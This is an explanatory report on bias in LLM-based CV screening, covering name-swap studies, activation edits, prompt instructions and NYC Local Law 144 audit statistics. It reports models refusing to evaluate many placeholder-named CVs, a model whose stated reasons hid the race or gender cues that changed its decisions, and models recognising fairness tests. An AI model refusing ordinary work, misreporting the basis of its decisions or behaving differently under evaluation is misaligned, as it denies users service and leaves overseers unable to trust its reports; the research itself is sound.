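Information can also be present in a CV without affecting any decision. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had LLMs write German CVs from 30 anonymous profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-counting model still correctly classified the deleted name as male or female for 82.5% of ChatGPT's CVs and 87.7% of Gemini's. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which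 the LLMs used more often for women. The model could barely distinguish CVs written for Turkish names from those written for German ones. The researchers point out that such traces make bias possible but are not evidence of it.

The evidence that models use ethnicity has to come from the head-to-head and shortlist tests. Because the rest of each CV was identical, the added details must have caused the differences in outcome. But some details are also more impressive than others, so their effect may not have come from revealing ethnicity. Seven of the ten sets of details for Chinese candidates include a position of responsibility, such as captain, president or sergeant, compared with three of the ten White sets (not counting a lead role in a school musical), one of the Indian sets and none of the Malay sets. This is close to the order of the win rates, so the models may have been favouring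 leadership.

Tan and colleagues ran a further test that avoids this problem. For 98 of the jobs, they gave four models CVs that differed only in the language line. The Mandarin version did best with all four models, so leadership cannot explain everything. The gap between the best and worst languages was 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini but only 0.8 for Mistral Small.

Even this does not prove that the models used ethnicity. Mandarin is useful even in jobs that do not require it, because three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese. A model that scores Mandarin as a skill would favour Chinese applicants without inferring anyone's ethnicity. In both cases a Malay applicant would lose out and might have a claim of indirect discrimination, but the employer would need a different remedy for each.

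The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, which further limits the result. Their Malay women do henna art and their Chinese men build computers, whereas real applicants mix interests from several lists. The stereotypes probably made candidates easier to identify, especially by gender. In the Singapore experiment, adding hobbies raised the gender score from 0.861 to 0.980. In the real American CVs that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, deleting hobbies made no difference to how well a word-based model could tell men from women. The language line is more realistic, since many people in Singapore could truthfully write "English, Malay". Tan and colleagues say their figures measure how vulnerable the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

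### Changing what the model represents

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses race by changing its internal representation of race and leaving the CV alone. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using anonymised CVs for IT jobs. To each CV they added one line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). They matched the two types of college roughly by city and academic standing. Four open models, all instructed not to discriminate, recommended more interviews for applicants from the historically Black colleges.

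The models might have been reacting to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. To check, the researchers used the fact that an LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. They ran the models on a separate set of invented scenarios about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference as a "race direction". They then moved every new CV to the midpoint along this direction:

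*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*)*u*

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the race direction scaled to length 1, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about White people averaged 4 along the direction and texts about Black people averaged −2, the midpoint would be 1. A CV at −1.5 and another at 3 would both move to 1, and nothing else about them would change. The researchers did the same for gender.

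The table shows the advantage for applicants from historically Black colleges, in percentage points, averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, yet neutralising it removed most of the advantage. This is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it. The direction might also carry information about things correlated with race, and in Gemma 3 12B the edit created a small advantage for the other group. A similar edit for ethnicity on the Singapore CVs would help to show whether the models favoured Chinese applicants or just applicants who spoke Mandarin or had captained a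 team.

A model's internal representation can also shift without a visible change in its output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared statements from experts and novices to find a direction that represents a person's expertise. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards "novice" along this direction cut the share of IT candidates it would hire from 78% to 53%. When users mentioned their background while asking work questions, their race or gender sometimes shifted the model's estimate of their expertise, but the reading level of its answers hardly changed. The evidence for these race and gender effects is shaky because the paper's text describes differences, while a figure caption reports no significant ones.

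### Deleting more of the CV

In the Singapore experiment, deleting the final section would have removed all the bias, because the rest of the CV was the same for everyone. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from Japan, where replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the models' slight preference for women. The name was the only clue to gender, so the men's and women's CVs were identical without it. However, the placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of these CVs.

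Real CVs contain many more clues. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer models and found that bias linked to names had mostly faded in the newer ones, but bias linked to the type of college had not. Deleting names would not remove this college bias, which affected about 40% of occupations in Llama 3.1, up from 20% in Llama 3.

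Each further deletion also loses information, though hobbies are the easiest to give up. Activities can show that someone has led a team, and languages can be a qualification, like Nadia's Bengali. An employer could instead ask every applicant whether they speak the languages the job requires and whether they have led a team, without asking which team.

The employer would have to do this for everyone. An applicant who is the only one to leave out such details may be at a disadvantage, since even the least favoured group in Singapore beat the neutral CV 58% of the time. For applicants who use an LLM to write their CVs, Leininger and colleagues recommend the easier option of leaving their name out of the prompt, so that the LLM cannot tailor its wording to the name.

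### Telling the model not to discriminate

Adding an instruction against bias to the prompt takes little effort and removes no information from the CV. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement on fairness, on CVs that included names. With a simple prompt, all the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When the researchers added details of a real employer, such as Meta's office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same CV. The models also favoured women over men.

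With the legal reminder and the simple prompt, Mistral Small accepted 90% of both Black and White candidates. With the same reminder and Meta's details, it accepted 44.1% of Black candidates and 29.7% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference to the commercial models' results.

Karvonen and Marks call such shifts unpredictable, but the acceptance rate may partly explain them, since a small preference matters less under a lenient cut-off. Gemma 2 27B still accepted about 80% of candidates with Meta's details, and its racial gap was only 2 points. When the commercial models had to give reasons first, they accepted roughly 80% to 87% and the gap nearly vanished. The gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10%. An employer should therefore test its instruction with the full prompt and cut-off it will use.

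Reading the models' reasons would not have exposed the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. It treated the government and military experience as transferable for Williams but counted it against Baker. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 CVs, and its reasoning did not mention either for any of them.

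Instructions can also backfire. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models on invented job applicants. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate more than doubled its racial disparity. Telling it to disregard affirmative action made it reject everyone, which eliminated the disparity but made the model useless for hiring. In the Japanese experiment, an instruction to ignore names and gender had no significant effect on the preference for women.

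### Editing the model

The internal edit worked better than any instruction. With Meta's details in the prompt, it typically cut the gaps to less than one percentage point, averaged over the four instructions. With the legal reminder, the edit raised Mistral Small's impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.90, and the model accepted 30.2% of White candidates and 27.0% of Black candidates.

The edit lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also led Gemma 3 12B to accept 67% of candidates instead of 54%, so an employer might have to reset its cut-off. Nguyen and Tan used a different edit, which reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57% but could fail when they changed the prompt's format.

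The vendor would usually have to make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. Karvonen and Marks also covered only Black and White candidates, and men and women, so a vendor in Singapore would need new directions for Malay and Indian applicants. Even then, the edit would only stop the model from using ethnicity. If the model favours Mandarin as a skill, it would still do so, and the employer would have to decide whether the job requires Mandarin.

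## Name-swap tests of language models: why the results disagree

A name-swap test changes only the name on a CV, so any difference in the decision must come from the name or from chance. Researchers have run many of these tests on LLMs, with conflicting results. An early test, by Wilson and Caliskan in 2024, used three embedding models, which turn CVs and job adverts into lists of numbers and rank the CVs by how closely they match the advert. The models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Tests from 2026 mostly find that LLMs choosing whom to interview slightly favour women and Black applicants, or treat everyone alike. When LLMs estimate salaries, they still tend to give higher figures for men.

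### Counting the pairs that split

Gao and colleagues made 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and asked whether to advance it.

When a model advances both profiles in a pair, or rejects both, the two groups' callback rates change by the same amount, so the pair has no effect on the gap between them. Only pairs with different decisions affect it. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

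gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

White names won 953 of these 1,396 split pairs. If names made no difference, each split would be like a coin toss and White names would win about 698, give or take 40, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

This reasoning requires both groups to have the same applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report nearly getting this wrong. When they reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones on a five-point scale, but their sampling had given the Black names weaker applications. When both groups had the same applications, the rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points.

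The table shows seven of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap favours | Gender gap favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
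| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

Of the 13 models released after 2023, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps would not count as clear under the stricter standard needed when running 14 tests. Twelve of the later models were also tested for gender bias, and ten favoured women while two showed no clear gap.

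Most of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5's racial gap is about the same size in percentage points as the one Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 advanced 91%, so its impact ratio was 0.98 and theirs was 0.92. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap matters more because the model advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79, which just fails the four-fifths rule. Title VII protects men and White applicants too, so an employer could not defend such a gap on the grounds that it favours a previously disadvantaged group.

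Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, but GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA 2, and found that on average women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV. So some models of that generation seem to have favoured women already, at least with a different prompt. Gao and colleagues also suggest that models have since been moving towards neutrality. GPT-5.4-mini fits that pattern, but GLM-5.1 came out a month later and still favoured Black names.

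### Better chances of an interview, but lower pay

Gerszberg and colleagues also asked each model what salary it would offer. Five of the seven models offered women less than men, even though women had done better on the hiring question. With all industries combined, the gap was under three cents on the dollar.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They took 2,484 anonymised CVs, made male and female versions of each, and had five LLMs estimate salaries. Each LLM played two personas, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and persona, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

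However, the two versions differed in more than the name. In one example, the female candidate is "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male candidate is "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effects of the name line and the wording, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and added two mixed versions of each, one with the man's name line and the woman's wording, and one with the reverse. The effect of the name line is the average difference between male and female name lines with the same wording, and the effect of the wording is the average difference between male and female wording with the same name line. The two effects add up to the total gap.

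These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary for the female versions:

| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Descriptive wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (could be chance) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

With the senior persona, the name line had a clear effect only in Llama. Overall, it mattered in four of the eight combinations, where it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. The wording mattered in all eight. The name line also includes a title and pronouns, so names alone may account for less.

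GPT-4o-mini was tested both in this experiment, where it gave lower salary estimates for women, and in the one by Gao and colleagues, where it advanced women more often. The two results need not conflict, because the lower salary estimates came from the wording. The name line had no clear effect on salary, though its estimated effect slightly favoured women. A salary test that changed only the names might therefore have found no difference.

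The wording could still harm women. If women more often describe themselves as empathetic and men as decisive, a model that recommends higher pay for "decisive" candidates will recommend lower pay for women on average, so the wording acts as a proxy for sex. Some of the wording may also be relevant to the job, since "technical lead" suggests different experience from "people manager".

The models also wrote short recommendations, which used more words about warmth for the female versions and more words about assertiveness for the male versions. Much of this wording repeated what the researchers had put into the CVs. Changing only the name line rarely made a detectable difference.

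### Ratings, rankings and the order of candidates

An earlier study of charitable aid found that LLMs favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question also changes the result in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, applications that differed only in the name. The models rated each application, accepted or rejected it, and ranked groups of four.

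None of the 36 comparisons the researchers planned in advance remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models advanced Black and White applicants at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The data on hiring rankings also ruled out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the aid study.

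Gao and colleagues had found that one of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The later test by Vohra and Ravikiran may have missed this because it used just 12 hiring profiles, each with 40 names. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the application is close to the model's cut-off, so if none of the 12 was borderline for Qwen, swapping names could not change its decisions. Gao and colleagues used thousands of adverts, so they probably had many more borderline cases.

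Another problem with side-by-side tests is that a tie between four identical CVs is little evidence of how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical. The models rated the four applications as tied every time when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When the researchers asked the models in a separate session what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Once the applications varied in quality, that figure fell to 2% and the ties disappeared.

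The order of the candidates can matter as much as their names. In the rankings with varied applications, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data were too noisy to show that the order effect was larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found order effects in the opposite direction. They gave four open models pairs of CVs for jobs in India, with one CV in each pair clearly stronger. All four models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. A test that always lists the White name first would mix order effects with racial bias, and could overstate or understate the bias depending on the model. Researchers can avoid this by showing every pair in both orders, but order can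 still affect the results for an employer that shows each pair only once.

### Instructions, cues and jobs

Small changes to the instructions can also change the size of a gap. In the salary experiment, Keita and colleagues sometimes told the models to base their estimate on the name only, although the models still received the whole CV. This widened the gap between men and women in eight of the ten combinations. For Mistral as an ordinary recruiter, the gap rose from $2,088 to $4,846. The instruction may have encouraged the model to use the name, so the larger figure is a poor estimate of the gap in normal use. In the tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. Two studies of the same model can therefore produce different impact ratios just because one includes a request for reasons.

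Researchers also choose different cues, and a model may not interpret them as intended. Keita and colleagues gave each CV a name and a line about affiliations to suggest one of six ethnic groups. When they asked four models to identify the group, the models nearly always labelled the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly, but they labelled the White versions as White only 8% of the time and usually answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and White applicants on these CVs is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of unknown race. Names can also suggest social class or a foreign background, and a name swap cannot separate these from race.

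Results for individual jobs vary even more. The largest pay gap Gerszberg and colleagues found was 11 cents on the dollar, for Mistral in consulting with one of the prompts. But they used only five CVs per industry and tried many combinations of model, prompt and industry, so the largest gap will overstate the typical one. An employer that hires consultants should run its own test on more consulting CVs before relying on either the 11 cents or the overall average.

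### Decisions that change without favouring anyone

A model can respond to names even when its average racial gap is zero. Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear racial gap, but it gave the two names different decisions in 2,282 pairs (9.5%). It advanced about a quarter of all profiles, so roughly one in five of those it advanced would have been rejected under the other name. About half of these reversals favoured the White name and half the Black name, so they nearly cancelled out in the average.

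In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied how such reversals can arise when one LLM summarises a CV for another to judge. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under names that suggested different races and genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the candidate suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name, and the evaluative sentence usually did too, but in a minority of cases it changed considerably, mainly with the three open models. When one CV for a chief executive's job carried an Asian woman's name, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff", but when it carried a Black man's name, Llama listed "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" as things he had done.

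The researchers then had two LLMs score candidates for fit from 1 to 10, using summaries that a Gemma model had written. The table shows how often a candidate's scores differed by at least two points across eight names.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

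When the judges read the CVs directly, they scored some groups slightly but consistently higher than others. When they were given only the evaluative sentence, GPT-4o-mini no longer favoured any group, and Gemma's differences between groups were negligible. Anyone comparing only the group averages would have seen an improvement, even though individual scores depended much more on the name.

Much of this instability has little to do with race. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the wording, the wording was also unstable when the researchers ran the same name twice with different random settings. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using this repeat run as a simple warning check. An employer can run each CV twice under the applicant's own name and have a person review the unstable cases, without needing to know anyone's race. The check would miss the remaining 12% to 28%.

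Extreme examples need the same caution. Roy and colleagues gave CVs Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes or with other groups, and found no significant overall difference. But after they removed two qualifications from one IT worker's CV, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the disadvantaged group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In another case, the CV with the disadvantaged group's surname scored 23 points higher. The researchers looked for such cases after seeing the data, and with 80 names for each CV, some large differences would appear by chance, though even these are a problem for the applicant who gets the lower score.

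### Did later training reverse the direction?

Developers train an LLM in two main stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Gao and colleagues suggest that pre-training taught models to favour White names and that newer kinds of post-training reversed this, but they did not test the idea. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, so their explanation depends on a change in how developers do it.

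Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, provide a partial test. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. Each model chose between two applicants for a job, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year, which signals age. They showed each pair in both orders and controlled for how well the applicants' skills, degrees and job titles matched the advert. By their regression results, the ten models divide as follows:

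| | Base versions | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured White names | 3 | 0 |
| No clear racial preference | 2 | 5 |
| Favoured Black names | 5 | 5 |
| Favoured men | 0 | 0 |
| No clear gender preference | 3 | 2 |
| Favoured women | 7 | 8 |

If the hypothesis were generally true, most of the base models would have favoured White names and men. Only three favoured White names, and none favoured men. Two of the ten, Granite 4 and Qwen 3.5, switched from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and Qwen's preference was about one percentage point in each direction.

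On average, post-training shifted the models' outputs towards Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points and towards women by 1.1, but Gemma 3 and Granite 4 account for nearly all of the racial shift. Qualifications also had little effect on the outputs of these two models' base versions, so their preference for White names may not show how a usable screening model would have behaved.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports a stronger effect. Base models showed small demographic differences, while models trained to follow instructions were far more sensitive to applicants' demographics. Post-training shifted the models' internal representations of race and gender towards higher chances of being hired, and their representation of disability towards lower chances. This supports the idea that post-training can create a preference for some groups,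 but fits less well with the idea that it reversed a strong preference for White names, since the base models' differences were small.

Both studies also found a group that was disadvantaged. In Bone and colleagues' test, post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. This change was larger and more consistent than those for race and gender. The researchers could examine each step of post-training for one model, Olmo 3. Its penalty for older applicants doubled from 5 to 10 points in the first step, when the model learned from examples of good answers. The same step removed a 2-point preference for Black names, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

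A better test would start with Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest preference for Black names in the study by Gao and colleagues and whose base version is public. If the base version favoured White names on the same 24,024 pairs, post-training must have reversed the direction in that model. If it already favoured Black names, the hypothesis would be wrong for that model. To explain the change between generations, researchers would also have to give one base model post-training typical of 2023 and, separately, post-training typical of later years, and find that only the later kind reversed the gap. They could then remove particular examples from the later training data to find which ones were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on GPT-3.5, because its base version is not public.

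### When many employers use similar models

Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between companies, so an applicant whom one company treated unfairly could try another. Trying another company helps less if its software makes the same mistakes. Suppose Nadia applies to ten insurers and each has a 60% chance of rejecting her. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That chance rises to 60% if all ten use the same model with the same settings and her CV is equally suitable for each job.

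Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. This would happen to about 1% of applicants if each model chose between the two applicants independently and with equal probability, and to about half if all the models agreed perfectly. The measured rates fell between these two figures, at 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

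Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Post-trained models were better at matching applicants to jobs, so they more often rejected the same weaker candidates. Employers would want this, although it leaves those candidates with fewer chances. Shared bias explains why some groups were excluded more than others. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across all combinations of race, gender and age.

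These rates depend heavily on the format. When the post-trained models rated one applicant at a time, between 47% and 55% of each group counted as excluded. The models were also fairly small, and all received the same prompt. Real employers write their own prompts, set different cut-offs and advertise different jobs, which should make their decisions less alike. The experiment shows that models from ten companies can share a bias against older applicants, so switching vendors may not help someone who keeps being rejected.

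### What a name-swap test cannot see

The bias against older applicants came from a graduation year, so a test that changed only names would have missed it. Such a test misses any proxy that stays the same in both versions of an application. Suppose a model takes 10 points off anyone from Nadia's postcode. If a researcher swaps her name for an English one and keeps the postcode, both versions lose 10 points and the test shows no gap. But if 80% of one group and 20% of another live there, the first group loses an average of 8 points and the second loses 2, so the penalty creates a 6-point gap between real applicants.

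A name-swap test also cannot show whether the model is equally accurate for different groups, because the test includes no data on who would have done the job well. The model that rejected everyone with a career gap would pass, since it treats a man and a woman with the same gap alike, but it would still reject many capable women. Finding this kind of error requires data on how people from both groups performed in the job, including some whom the model would have rejected.

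Most of these studies also test a general LLM with a short prompt, while an employer buys a complete product. The vendor may remove names before passing the CV to the LLM, in which case a name swap in the laboratory exaggerates the risk. It may add a description of the employer, which made the gaps much larger in Karvonen and Marks' experiments. It may feed one model's summary into another, or combine the LLM's score with other data. To find out how the product it bought behaves, an employer would have to submit matched applications through the normal application form.

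## New York City's Local Law 144: what a bias audit can and cannot detect

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit measures outcomes for real applicants, unlike a name-swap test, which uses invented ones. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

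The audit relies on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Because the ratio is based on real outcomes, the audit can detect bias caused by penalising certain postcodes, which a test that changes only applicants' names would miss.

### Which tools the law covers

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the law's details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that only transcribes speech is exempt, so the law does not require an audit of a speech recogniser by itself.

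Coverage therefore depends on both what a tool does and how an employer uses it. If Nadia's insurer were in New York and gave the software's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 60%, the law would not apply, but it would if the insurer reversed the weights. In the University of Washington experiment, people with full discretion still followed most of the software's advice, so a score that officially counts for 40% might determine far more than 40% of decisions.

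The law applies to screening at any stage, for jobs based at least partly in a New York office. Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for an alternative process, but they don't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

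### Reading an audit table

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of these, which makes 23 ratios. These calculations leave out age, disability and every other protected characteristic. The published summary must also give the number of applicants in each category, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

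The city's rules include a model table for a CV screen. These are some of its rows:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.84 |
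| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The screen treats men and women almost equally, and every racial category passes the four-fifths rule. Among the combinations of race and sex, only Native American women fall below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

The table also contains a mistake. The rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections, a selection rate of 43.5%. The row for all Hispanic applicants has 13 more applicants but 32 more selections, which is impossible. With the smaller figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of 0.97. The other racial categories add up correctly.

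Real audits contain similar errors. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In some, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Readers can catch these errors only because the city requires the counts as well as the ratios.

### Small groups

Suppose a tool selects 2 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men. The impact ratio is 0.5, far below 0.8. But a random draw of six people from the same 20 would select three of each sex only 37% of the time. The other 63% of draws would give one sex a ratio of 0.5 or lower. If the tool selected 200 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.5, but chance could not plausibly explain it.

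Native American women fail the four-fifths rule in the model table with a ratio of 0.79, but they would have passed with 0.90 if the screen had selected eight of the 17 instead of seven. The evidence of a disparity is stronger for Black applicants, who pass the rule with a ratio of 0.84, because a gap that large between groups of 390 and 797 would arise by chance only about one time in 100.

Comparing every group with the most-selected one adds to the problem, because when groups are small, the top one has often just been lucky. If a perfectly fair tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection and is applied to 14 groups of 20 people, the top group will typically have about 14 people selected. A group with the expected ten selected then has a ratio of 10/14, or 0.71.

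The city addresses this by letting auditors omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. *Null Compliance* found that auditors had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small, because in an audit of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 15,000, which is more than enough for a reliable ratio. Publishing every ratio with a confidence interval would show which ones are unreliable without leaving out large groups.

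### Pooled data and unrealistic cut-offs

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. They may combine records from several employers, even if those employers were filling different types of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling can reverse the result. Here are two employers using the same tool:

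| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 450 of 900 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Employer 2 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 1.00 |

Women have a lower selection rate than men at both employers but a higher one in the pooled data, where the impact ratio for men is 0.35. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the women applied to the employer with the high selection rate and most of the men to the one that selects very few applicants. Averaging the two employers' rates with equal weight gives 27.5% for women and 40% for men, an impact ratio of 0.69 for women. An auditor with the separate records could publish that figure, but nobody could calculate it from the pooled data alone. A single large employer can produce the same effect by pooling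 its warehouse and management jobs.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little about JetBlue from its audit.

For tools that score candidates, the rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, rather than the share that passed. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would take about 6.0% of the men and 4.0% of the women, a ratio of 0.66.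 The Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied rejected about 95% of applicants at this stage, so the median can be far from the cut-off an employer uses.

When there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 16% used test data. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and random scores will look fair however the tool treats real people.

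### Missing and guessed demographics

To calculate a ratio, an auditor has to know each applicant's sex and race, and many applicants decline to give them. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. To show how much this matters, they calculated limits for each group's selection rate:

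*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

*n* is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, *s* is how many of them the tool selected, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Both limits assume that all *x* applicants belong to this group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool selected none of them, and the upper limit that it selected them all.

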